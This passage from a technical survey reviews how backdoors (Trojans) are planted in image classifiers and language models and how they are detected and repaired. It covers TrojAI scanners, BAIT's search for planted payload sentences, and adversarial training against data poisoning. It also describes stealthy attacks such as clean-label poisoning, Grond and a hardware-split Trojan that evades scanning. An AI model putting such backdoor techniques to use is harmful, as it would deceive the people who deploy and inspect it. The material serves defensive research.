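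Text poses a different difficulty because a program cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most probable words. On 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them with Trojans, its AUC was around 0.9.

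Trigger inversion assumes that one pattern works on many inputs. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that it is effective against reusable patches but less so when the trigger depends on the input. Some attackers use a second network to compute a new trigger for every picture, so there is no single mask and pattern to find.

The recovered pattern can also be hard to recognise. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to make recovered triggers intelligible, and 100 people chose what each one showed from eight options. With one entry, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 3% an apple. A buyer could still show that such a pattern changes the label, but might not know what to look for on the road.

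### How the two methods compare

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method. A dash means that they list no result.

| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, four rounds, 2020–21 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Text sentiment, two rounds, 2021 | – | 0.94–0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
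| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |

Weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion or better where the suspect models closely resembled the reference models, and it fell behind where they varied. In the 2022 object-detection round, all the models came from two architectures and one dataset, and the methods tied. In the 2023 round, the evaluators mixed datasets and architectures, and weight analysis dropped to 0.75. These figures support a narrower claim than that of Reese and colleagues, who call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew.

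A high score in one round was also a poor predictor of the score in the next. The evaluators took detectors from three of the traffic-sign rounds and ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. One team's entries did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the others, although the task was the same in all three. A buyer should therefore expect a detector to do worse on an unfamiliar model than its published AUC suggests.

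One of the TrojAI teams recommends analysing the weights of every model first, because this is fast, and then running full trigger inversion on those that seem suspicious, because inversion produces evidence.

### Natural Trojans and false alarms

The outlier test in the road-sign example flags any label that is unusually easy to reach, so it also flags natural Trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data. Natural Trojans caused many of TrojAI's false alarms. They were common in the 2020 rounds whose models were not adversarially trained, since adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small patches.

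Ex-Ray tries to tell natural and planted Trojans apart by comparing sets of neurons inside the network. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when exchanged between ordinary stop signs and ordinary speed-limit signs, swap their labels. These neurons represent the natural difference between the two signs. It then does the same with ordinary stop signs and stop signs that carry the recovered pattern. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the pattern works by imitating a speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If they differ, the network has a route to "speed limit" that ordinary signs don't use, which points to a planted Trojan.

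Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of the existing scanner ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%. This helps a buyer decide whether to trust the supplier, though a natural Trojan that Ex-Ray does not flag can still make a car misread a stop sign.

### What combining detectors gained

If detectors make different mistakes, combining them should work better than using any single one. The evaluators tested this on the first nine rounds by feeding the best detectors' scores into a second model, which learned how much weight to give each. They measured the results by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. Giving every model a 50% chance of containing a Trojan results in a cross-entropy of 0.69.

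On the test models, a combination of detectors came first in all nine rounds. However, the detectors in the combinations had been chosen using the test results, so the holdout models were the fairer trial. On the holdout models, a combination came first in only five of the nine rounds. In the second round, one combination scored 0.267 on the test models (lower is better) but 0.716 on the holdout models, which is worse than answering "50%" every time. The best single detector scored 0.383.

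The detectors' scores were strongly correlated, and many of the entries were successive versions of one team's program. The detectors tended to fail on the same models, so a vote among them could not correct those errors. In a later experiment, combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from one team. A second scanner is therefore most useful to a buyer if it works on a different principle from the first.

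### Repairing a model

A buyer who finds a Trojan can discard the model. If there is no clean replacement and training one would cost too much, the alternative is repair. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_\text{before} - \text{ASR}_\text{after}}{\text{ASR}_\text{before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_\text{after}}{\text{accuracy}_\text{before}}$$

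ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy means clean accuracy. Suppose a repair lowers a classifier's ASR from 94% to 9.4% and its accuracy from 92% to 87.4%. The fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Despite this seemingly good score, the sticker would still fool the car almost one time in ten. For a model that never had a Trojan, the first factor is set to 1, so the score reflects only the lost accuracy.

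To prune a network, the defender runs clean pictures through it, deletes the neurons that stay mostly inactive, and usually trains the rest a little to recover the lost accuracy. This works if the Trojan uses different neurons from the normal task, which *Fine-Pruning* reports is often the case. If they share neurons, pruning damages both.

Fine-tuning continues training on clean data in the hope of removing the Trojan. Ordinary fine-tuning may do little to remove it, because clean pictures don't contain the trigger and so never produce the error. A TrojAI team developed a method called Selective Amnesia to address this. It first trains the network on clean pictures with random labels, which wrecks both the normal function and the Trojan. It then restores the normal function with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. None of these contain the trigger, so the network doesn't relearn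 the Trojan.

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the suspect one on clean inputs. The student should learn the useful behaviour without being exposed to the trigger. One version needs about 5% of the clean training data, which a buyer may not have. Photographs of road signs are cheap to collect, but suitable medical scans can be expensive and hard to get.

Other defences leave the weights alone and filter or reject individual inputs. An input filter might blur the image slightly, assuming that triggers consist of fine detail. It needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it lets through triggers made of gradual changes across the whole image, which researchers have already built. Sample rejection withholds the model's prediction when an input looks suspicious. STRIP, for example, blends the input with other images and checks how much the predicted label varies. The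 label varies for a clean stop sign but stays the same when the sign carries a strong trigger. A car that uses sample rejection needs a safe fallback for rejected signs.

One TrojAI team trained a separate network to judge inputs, using 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with Trojans. It compares the activations that an input causes with those of 300 clean reference pictures, and either rejects the input or replaces the activations with corrected ones. Against simple weight pruning, it did far better:

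| Repair | Attack success rate left | Clean accuracy, Trojan models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94–0.97 |

The clean models were 51% accurate after pruning, so pruning every download as a precaution would not be worthwhile. The better methods relied on suitable reference pictures and on many similar classifiers whose known Trojans were all patches. In a related test, using reference pictures from a different domain raised the remaining attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

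Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Even the best repair in the table left some triggers working, and the evaluators knew this only because they had planted the triggers and kept pictures that contained them. A buyer has no such pictures, so can't measure what is left of the Trojan. Running trigger inversion again after the repair is a partial check, because it can miss the same kinds of trigger as before. Some researchers have worked on repairs with a mathematical guarantee, but current methods can't guarantee that the whole Trojan is gone.

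### Language models

The same authors are much more pessimistic about language models, writing that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". A trigger for an image classifier, such as a sticker, has to fit into a picture, but a language model's trigger could be a phrase, a topic or a turn in a conversation. The payload is also harder to identify, because a language model can write anything, whereas a road-sign classifier has a short list of labels to try.

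Yet four teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's 2024 language-model round. One of them used BAIT, which looks for the payload and ignores the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Visit the site below for your refund" whenever a secret phrase appears. The training also teaches the model to follow each word of that sentence with the next. If a tester asks a question without the secret phrase and starts the model's answer with "Visit", the model is likely to continue with "the site below".

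To use this, BAIT takes a set of harmless prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) as the start of the answer. After each start, it averages the probabilities of the possible next tokens over all the prompts. In a Trojan model, the attacker's sentence stays probable across all the prompts, whereas no long sequence does in a clean model, because the continuation depends on the question. With few prompts, the attacker's next token may not have the highest average, so BAIT follows several likely continuations at each step. It flags the model if a sequence scores above 0.9.

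BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them with Trojans. Five older search methods, adapted to the same job, averaged 0.61. Three of the models were commercial models that BAIT's developers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so BAIT doesn't need access to the weights.

Another of the four teams looked for memorised text. Its method computes

$$P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

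for the beginning $x$ and the continuation $y$ of a passage. The value is high when the beginning makes the continuation far more likely than it would otherwise be. A trigger followed by a fixed answer fits this description, since training has stamped the pair into the model as a unit.

The four perfect scores are less conclusive than they look. The hidden test set held only 12 models, too few to distinguish a detector that never fails from one that fails one time in twenty. All the Trojans had fixed trigger phrases and fixed answers, and the evaluators included only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When they later tested 12 models with less reliable triggers, the four detectors that had scored perfectly all did worse, and the worst of them was close to guessing. On smaller question-answering models, by contrast, unreliable triggers had lowered the typical detector's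 AUC by less than 0.05. Unreliable triggers matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may need it to work only occasionally.

Another experiment suggests that the payload's position matters as well as its wording. The evaluators took 40 Trojan language models whose triggers they knew and tested whether a simple measurement of the hidden activations could reveal an active Trojan. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's sentence came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. In most models the signal was already present after the fourth of 32 layers. The method requires examples of the trigger, so it can't replace a scanner, but it shows that some Trojans inherently produce a weaker signal than others.

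Repair was less successful than detection. In the language-model repair round, the highest-scoring entry on one version of the leaderboard left an average attack success rate of 66%. Another entry reduced it to 41%, but the repaired models then scored 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is the score expected from guessing. A newer approach, Tele-LoRA, uses a small network to predict a correction to the weights from the model's activations on harmless sentences. This avoids the memory-intensive computation of ordinary fine-tuning, but the network has to be trained on language models with known Trojans.

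BAIT, published in 2025, gives buyers a practical way to search models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters for a fixed sentence that an attacker has planted. That is good reason to soften the verdict for this class of Trojan. BAIT cannot find a payload that is a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, because the wording differs every time. TrojAI ended before its teams could test reasoning models, agents or the largest language models, and Yu and colleagues' fast scanner, from May 2026, covers only image classifiers. The divided Trojan that Amgain, Paria and colleagues described in November 2026 produces its fixed refusal only on an altered chip, so a buyer who runs BAIT on trusted hardware would not find it.

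## Adversarial training on inputs

A finished model may already have a Trojan in its weights by the time anyone inspects or repairs it. A developer who trains the road-sign classifier can act earlier, but an attacker may have tampered with some of the training photographs, and the developer usually can't tell which ones. Adversarial training looks like a natural defence, because a network that keeps its answer when someone alters the picture might also keep it when someone puts a sticker on the sign.

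Since 2020, researchers have reported that adversarial training almost eliminated the Trojan in some experiments and turned a weak Trojan into a strong one in others. Much of the difference comes from the kind and size of the alterations used in training.

### One training step

The program takes a picture $x$ with its label $y$ and first searches for the alteration that hurts the network most. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small move:

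$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(x_k + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(W, x_k, y))\big)$$

The search starts from the original picture, $x_0 = x$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, how the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The program keeps only the direction and moves each pixel by a fixed step $\eta$ so that the loss rises. The symbol $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ means that any pixel that has gone beyond the perturbation budget returns to the limit. After $K$ rounds, the program adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered picture:

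$$W \leftarrow W - \gamma \,\nabla_W L(W, x_K, y)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weights stay fixed during the search, and the picture stays fixed during the adjustment.

A common setting for small colour images gives each pixel a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and changes it in five steps of 2 levels. Suppose a pixel starts at 120 and brightening it raises the loss every time. Four steps take it to 128, and the fifth would take it to 130, which is over budget, so the program returns it to 128. The search needs five gradient calculations and updating the network's weights needs one more, so training takes roughly six times as much computation as usual.

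Now suppose the picture is poisoned: a stop sign with a yellow sticker and the false label "speed limit". The program cannot detect that the label is false, so it searches for an alteration that makes "speed limit" less likely and then trains the network to answer "speed limit" despite it. If the search can scramble the sticker, the network is rarely trained on an intact sticker with the false label and has little to learn the Trojan from. If the allowed alteration is too small to damage the sticker, it survives every step while fainter details get corrupted, and it becomes one of the most dependable clues in the picture.

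A budget of 8 levels is too small to erase most visible stickers. A sticker 100 levels brighter than its surroundings stays at least 84 levels brighter, even if the search darkens the whole sticker by 8 levels and brightens everything around it by 8.

### Experiments in which it strengthened the Trojan

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested this with a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. On road signs, this would mean putting yellow stickers on real speed-limit signs and keeping the label "speed limit". Someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The attack is also weak, because the network can recognise a speed-limit sign without the sticker and is therefore less likely to learn it.

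Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training pictures with a trigger patch in the bottom-right corner. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then trained one network normally and one adversarially on the same poisoned data.

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
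| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, an attack that had barely worked succeeded about two-thirds of the time after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9% with only 1% of the images poisoned, and from 31.1% to 69.8% with a single-pixel trigger. Placing the trigger in a random corner had little effect on the success rate against adversarially trained networks.

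Weng and colleagues found that interval bound propagation, a certified defence, had the same effect. It trains a network so that a calculation can prove, for many pictures, that no alteration within the budget changes the label. On MNIST it raised the attack's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. The proof doesn't cover a patch, which lies outside the budget.

Weng and colleagues argue that an image classifier normally relies on many faint patterns that help to predict the label but that people can't see. Small alterations easily destroy these patterns, and adversarial training teaches the network to rely instead on sturdier features such as shapes. When Weng's team mapped which pixels most affected the answers, the adversarially trained network's maps followed the visible objects more closely. A trigger is also sturdy, and the attacker pairs it with the target label, so an adversarially trained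 network learns it more readily.

This explanation doesn't fit all of their results. They class one of their triggers, which removes the blue from a small region, as a fragile, pixel-level pattern. Adversarial training should have discouraged the network from using it, but the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the accepted paper questioned the framing of the result as a "trade-off", which suggests that any gain in robustness to adversarial examples reduces robustness to Trojans. According to the meta-review, the experiments supported the narrower claim that adversarially trained networks rely on different features and therefore more readily learn triggers that agree with the image's true class. On this reading, the result may not apply to attacks that use false labels.

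The narrower reading is better supported, but the broad one is still repeated. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical work on attacks and defences, cites five earlier studies as generally observing greater vulnerability to Trojans.

### Effects on other defences

Weng and colleagues also examined how adversarial training affects defences used before and after it. Two established methods look for poisoned pictures in the training set by examining the activations they cause in the network, assuming that poisoned pictures form a separate group. When 5% of the ImageNet pictures were poisoned, all the pictures these methods removed using the ordinary network were poisoned, but only about half of those removed using the adversarially trained network were. With the latter, the methods therefore discarded many clean pictures and left many poisoned ones in the training set.

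Adversarial training did, however, make backdoors easier to remove after training. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover a likely trigger, then fine-tuned the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10 with a complex watermark as the trigger, the attack's success rate after this repair was 39.3% in the ordinary network and 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet the figures were 39.8% and 4.0%. The recovered pattern also looked more like the real trigger when it came from the adversarially trained network. Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to protect against both kinds of attack.

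That is promising, but in both comparisons the ordinary networks had Trojans from falsely labelled pictures, while the adversarially trained ones had clean-label Trojans. Some of the difference may therefore come from the type of poisoning rather than adversarial training, and these figures don't show how much.

### An opposite result on the same digits

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reported that adversarial training defeated a Trojan on MNIST that used an "X" as its trigger and 0 as its target label. With 5% poisoning, the Trojan succeeded every time after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. With heavier poisoning, its success rate after adversarial training was at most 5%. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) presents the same experiment, so it is not a second confirmation.

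The training errors suggest that adversarial training worked because it kept the network from fitting the poisoned pictures. After ordinary training with 5% poisoning, the network got only 1% of its training pictures wrong, so it must have learned most of the poisoned ones. After adversarial training, it got 7% wrong. This rose to 33% as the poisoning increased, while the error on clean test pictures stayed at or below 6%.

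This fits the meta-review's narrower claim. If a picture of a 7 with an "X" is labelled 0, the digit contradicts the label, so a network that relies on robust shapes should be much less likely to learn to associate the "X" with 0. A clean-label attack creates no such contradiction. This explanation is only plausible, though, because the two MNIST experiments also used different triggers and neither varied the labelling alone.

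*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapted adversarial training to poisoned data and recommended it as a general defence against tampering. The following year, a group working on the same problem called the method's performance unsatisfactory.

### The kind and size of the alteration

That group (Gao, Wu and colleagues) compared four kinds of alteration at several budgets in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). They trained networks on poisoned pictures from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of ten. Two kinds of alteration change pixel values, with a limit on either the change to each pixel or the total change to the picture. Perceptual alterations limit the difference between the original and altered pictures as measured by a neural network, which stands in for human vision. Spatial alterations shift pixels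 slightly without changing their colours, with a penalty on the amount of movement.

Their first trigger was a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels. When they trained on brightness changes, the Trojan at first grew stronger as the budget increased, as Weng and colleagues had found, but above a certain budget it grew weaker. Training on spatial alterations worked too, and reduced accuracy much less.

| Training on CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
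|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Brightness changes of up to 12 levels | about 80% | 100% |
| Brightness changes of up to 16 levels | about 70% | close to 0% |
| Worst-case spatial shifts | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Random spatial shifts | 83.68% | 44.98% |

Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete because Weng and colleagues did not explore large enough budgets. They suspect that spatial shifts work by breaking up the checkerboard. Moving a few pixels by a small distance ruins a nine-pixel pattern but hardly changes the outline of a ship or a dog. The last two rows of the table show that searching for the worst-case shift also matters. Random shifts take far less computation, but at about the same clean accuracy they left the Trojan working almost half the time.

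A trigger that covers the whole picture needs a different alteration. The Blended attack mixes a faint image of Hello Kitty into every poisoned picture. Brightness changes of up to 4 levels reduced its success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, with clean accuracy at 87.17%, while spatial shifts reduced it only to about 80%. Small brightness changes can disrupt a faint overlay, but small shifts leave most of it recognisable because it covers so many pixels.

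### Combining two alterations

A developer doesn't know whether the attacker used a patch or an overlay, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial shifts with brightness changes of up to 2 levels in a method they called composite adversarial training. They tested it against seven attacks, most of them with false labels, and compared it with other defences. The table gives averages over the seven attacks, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

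| Defence | Needs clean data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.41% / 97.24% | 75.89% / 97.85% |
| Fine-pruning | yes | 92.17% / 79.00% | 60.29% / 43.90% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | yes | 88.20% / 7.77% | 61.80% / 20.80% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | no | 80.48% / 61.16% | 64.32% / 45.09% |
| Composite adversarial training | no | 81.60% / 2.44% | 56.18% / 5.46% |

Neural Attention Distillation is a form of the distillation described in the previous section. Anti-Backdoor Learning finds images that the network learns suspiciously fast and trains the network to forget them. It worked almost perfectly against some attacks and hardly at all against others. Composite training kept the success rate of every attack below 6% on CIFAR-10. Its results on CIFAR-100 were a little less even, and one attack that overlaid random noise still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

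Clean accuracy fell sharply, by almost 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and almost 20 on CIFAR-100, a relative drop of about a quarter on the latter. On CIFAR-10, a developer with some clean data could have kept nearly seven points more accuracy by using Neural Attention Distillation, but with a somewhat higher attack success rate.

Other pairs of alterations gave similar protection as long as one was spatial. Combining brightness changes with perceptual alterations failed against patches, because neither can break up a patch.

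### Attackers who prepare for the training

Gao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the adversarial training. This attacker makes small changes to 1% of the training pictures, computed to make the trigger work on an adversarially trained network. When the network was trained on brightness changes of up to 8 levels, the attack's success rate never exceeded 2.79%.

This test is weaker than it looks because the same attack succeeded less than half the time even against ordinary training. Gao and colleagues suspect that the attacker's optimisation problem was too hard to solve well. They also ran the test only against brightness changes, not the spatial and composite versions they recommend. Their earlier results show that an attacker who expects brightness changes has an easier option, a plain checkerboard. An attack designed for the composite method might succeed much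 more often than the one tested.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) describes Grond, a Trojan with a better record than earlier ones. The attacker controls the training and delivers a finished model. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes no CIFAR-10 pixel by more than 8 levels and resembles features of the target class. The attack spreads the Trojan over many neurons, so none of them stands out.

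| Network | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.04% | 89.69% | 93.43% | 88.56% |
| VGG-16 | 90.10% | 85.78% | 92.57% | 85.64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.07% | 64.30% | 92.38% | 86.67% |

Adversarial training lowered Grond's success rate by 4 to 17 percentage points in Xu and Koffas's results, although they conclude that it does not lower the rate. The Trojan still worked 64% to 90% of the time, so the defence failed.

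The result is surprising because brightness changes had worked well against faint overlays like Grond's. However, Grond's poisoned images are correctly labelled and its trigger resembles the class it represents, so one would expect this result from the meta-review's narrower claim.

In another of their measurements, the ResNet-18 network still classified 62.24% of test pictures correctly under a PGD attack after adversarial training, so PGD caused errors on at most 38%. Grond's trigger changed the answer on about 90% of the pictures it was tried on. If PGD was allowed changes as large as the trigger's, then on at least two pictures in five its search for the worst alteration missed one that would have succeeded.

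*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives a likely reason. It describes untargeted PGD attacks, which can produce any wrong label, on networks with Trojans. The attacks caused many errors, but these did not favour the Trojan's target label. PGD follows the slope of the loss from its starting point, and for most images the Trojan is not the nearest weakness. Adversarial training would then mostly address weaknesses unrelated to the Trojan. A developer also can't conclude that a network is clean because its errors don't favour one label.

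Adversarial training also has uneven effects on natural Trojans, which nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested five published ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained with different limits on the total change to each input. At a limit of 1, the success rate of one natural Trojan fell to 20%, but a network trained with a limit of 3 still had one that worked 60% of the time. Overall, adversarial training helped somewhat but noticeably reduced accuracy.

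### Adversarial fine-tuning as a repair

The buyer of a finished model can't change its original training but can apply the same idea by briefly fine-tuning the model on clean pictures, mixing altered and unaltered versions to preserve accuracy. The hope is that some of the altered pictures will activate the Trojan, which the clean pictures in ordinary fine-tuning never do.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) bases its method for erasing Trojans on a connection between adversarial examples and images that contain the trigger. If the two are similar enough, training against one also defends against the other. The PGD results above show that this can't be assumed.

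*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the altered pictures that this training would need. If a model's Trojan outputs "speed limit", a useful alteration to a clean picture of a stop sign makes that model answer "speed limit", while a Trojan-free model would still answer "stop sign". Such a picture contains something close to the trigger and little else that is misleading. Training on it should make the network forget the Trojan, just as networks often lose an old skill when they learn a conflicting one.

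The buyer has no Trojan-free model to check against, so BI-BAU, a method by Zhu and colleagues, uses the partly repaired network as a substitute. It computes altered pictures with the current network, uses them to improve the network, and repeats. Extra terms in the loss steer the weight changes towards undoing the Trojan and away from weights that matter for ordinary pictures.

On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU reduced the attack success rate more than two older forms of adversarial fine-tuning, I-BAU and SAU. Each method used clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Averaged over eight Trojans, the attack success rate fell from 99.64% to 33.77% with I-BAU, 9.96% with SAU and 1.41% with BI-BAU. BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy from 89.91% to 85.60%, a far smaller loss than composite training caused.

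The averages hide large differences between Trojans. I-BAU reduced the attack success rate of the simple patch Trojan to 1.50% but left that of Narcissus, a clean-label Trojan, at 99.68%. Clean-label triggers share features with the target class, so it is hard to make the network ignore the trigger without also making it worse at recognising the class. BI-BAU removed these Trojans, but with a larger loss of accuracy, which exceeded ten percentage points for SIG, another clean-label Trojan.

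A low success rate after repair doesn't prove that the Trojan is gone. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the repaired networks on data that included a few poisoned pictures. Clean networks resist learning the Trojan this way, so if it comes back quickly, much of it was still in the weights. They also tested an attacker who can only send pictures to the network and observe its answers. The averages in this table cover ten Trojans. The last row is a reference case where the defender has the real trigger.

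| Repair | Clean accuracy | Success after repair | Success after brief retraining | Success of the query-only attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |

SAU had mostly hidden the Trojan. BI-BAU came close to the reference case, a strong result for a defender who has never seen the trigger. It was less thorough on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, where brief retraining brought the simple patch Trojan back to 54.98%.

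I-BAU's results also differ between laboratories, which is another reason for caution. Zhu and colleagues found that it reduced the patch Trojan to 1.50%, whereas Xu and Koffas, using the same type of network and the same data set, found that 76.02% remained. Xu and Koffas gave I-BAU only 1% of the training data, which may explain the difference, but it can't explain why I-BAU did better against Narcissus in their tests, leaving 51.74%. The method seems sensitive to details that a buyer would not know how to set.

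Grond remained effective after I-BAU, with an attack success rate of 93.92%. Zhu and colleagues did not include it among the ten Trojans in their main comparison, so it is unclear whether BI-BAU can remove it.

### What a developer has to decide

A developer who has some clean data may not need adversarial training. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses ten verified pictures per class. During training, it discards pictures whose labels don't match the nearest class of verified pictures, and makes the network unlearn pictures that lie far from all the verified ones of their class. Against three benchmark attacks, accuracy stayed above 90% and attack success below 2%. Training took 4.4 hours instead of 3.8.

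Guo and colleagues say that training on altered pictures generally fails against strong triggers, so they left such methods out of their comparison. Gao and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule. But nobody has shown in a direct comparison that composite training is worth the extra effort when clean pictures are available. The case for it is stronger when the developer can't verify even ten pictures per class, or needs resistance to adversarial examples anyway.

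The alterations must be able to damage the trigger, and if the trigger is unknown, a combination that includes spatial shifts is needed. Gao and colleagues tested tiny checkerboards and patches of random pixels, which are easy to scramble, and this leaves a gap in the evidence. Spatial shifts might do little against the road-sign sticker that Gu and colleagues used, because a plain yellow square looks much the same after its pixels have moved slightly.

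The budget needs testing at several values because a moderate increase can make the results worse. With brightness changes alone, a developer who raised the limit to 12 levels and stopped there would have had a less accurate network and a Trojan that always worked.

The acceptable loss of accuracy depends on the use. On the CIFAR-10 averages, composite training raises the number of errors per 1,000 pictures from about 56 to 184. A car maker could hardly accept that for road signs, because the classifier would misread untouched signs far more often than an attacker is likely to appear. The loss also seems to grow with the number of labels, and a road-sign classifier may have dozens.

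It is hard to tell from the usual measurements whether adversarial training has failed to stop a Trojan. In Weng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood PGD attacks on 48.9% of images, while the ordinary network withstood none. The adversarially trained network would have looked safer, but its Trojan worked 99.9% of the time. A developer can test for this failure by planting Trojans in a copy of the training data, using patches and overlays with both true and false labels, and checking how many survive the chosen training.

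Errors during the real training run may also reveal a Trojan. In the MNIST experiment with the "X", the adversarially trained network made more errors on its training pictures than on clean test pictures, because it could not fit the false labels. Pictures that the network keeps getting wrong are therefore worth checking by hand. A clean-label Trojan does not cause these errors, because every label is correct. The developer can still use trigger inversion on the finished network. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, this recovered even a complex watermark fairly well after adversarial training.

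## Adversarial training on hidden activations and weights

Adversarial training on images prepares a network for altered images, but the hardware Trojans that Clements and Lao simulated alter values partway through the calculation instead. A network that withstands every small change to its input might therefore still fail when a few of its neurons produce wrong values. Clements and Lao suggested adversarial training as a defence, but they expected adversarial samples to be "much harder to control" than in ordinary adversarial training because the Trojan acts in a hidden layer.

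A trainer can instead alter the hidden activations or the weights during training. Researchers have tried both, though mostly to remove model Trojans or to cope with faulty memory.

### Where to place the alteration

Split the network at a hidden layer, and call the layers up to that point $f$ and the remaining layers $g$, so that the network computes $g(f(x))$. Latent adversarial training solves

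$$\min_{W} \;\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}} \;\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\; y\big)$$

The weights $W$ include those of both parts. The budget $\epsilon$ usually limits the length of $\delta$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To train against altered weights, the program solves

$$\min_{W} \;\; \max_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \;\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}} \; L(W+V,\; x,\; y)$$

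where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of weight changes allowed. The hidden alteration $\delta$ can differ from picture to picture, whereas a single weight change $V$ has to do its damage across all of them.

The two are related because $(W_l+V)h = W_l h + Vh$ in any one layer, so changing the weights by $V$ adds $Vh$ to the layer's sums. For example, if a neuron receives 2 and 3 and has weights 1 and −0.5, changing the second weight to −0.4 raises its sum by 0.3. The same change has no effect when another picture sends the neuron 2 and 0. An adversary that can alter the sum directly could add 0.3 in both cases.

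| Alteration placed on | Closest real attack | What the training usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A slightly altered picture | Internal states that no picture can produce |
| Hidden activations | A circuit that changes some neurons for a chosen input | Large changes to a few neurons |
| Weights | Flipped bits in memory | A change that occurs only when the trigger appears |

Hidden activations are therefore the natural place to train against the Trojans of Clements and Lao, but the usual budget, which limits the length of the change to $\epsilon$, is poorly suited to them. Suppose a layer has 5,880 neurons and $\epsilon$ is 2. The adversary may move every neuron by 0.026, or a single neuron by 2. A Trojan that moves two neurons by 5 each makes a change of length 7.1, far outside the budget. Clements and Lao's method searches for this kind of change, since it alters as few neurons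 as possible, and ReLU sets no theoretical upper limit on how far it can push each one.

### One step of latent training

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied the following procedure to each batch of examples.

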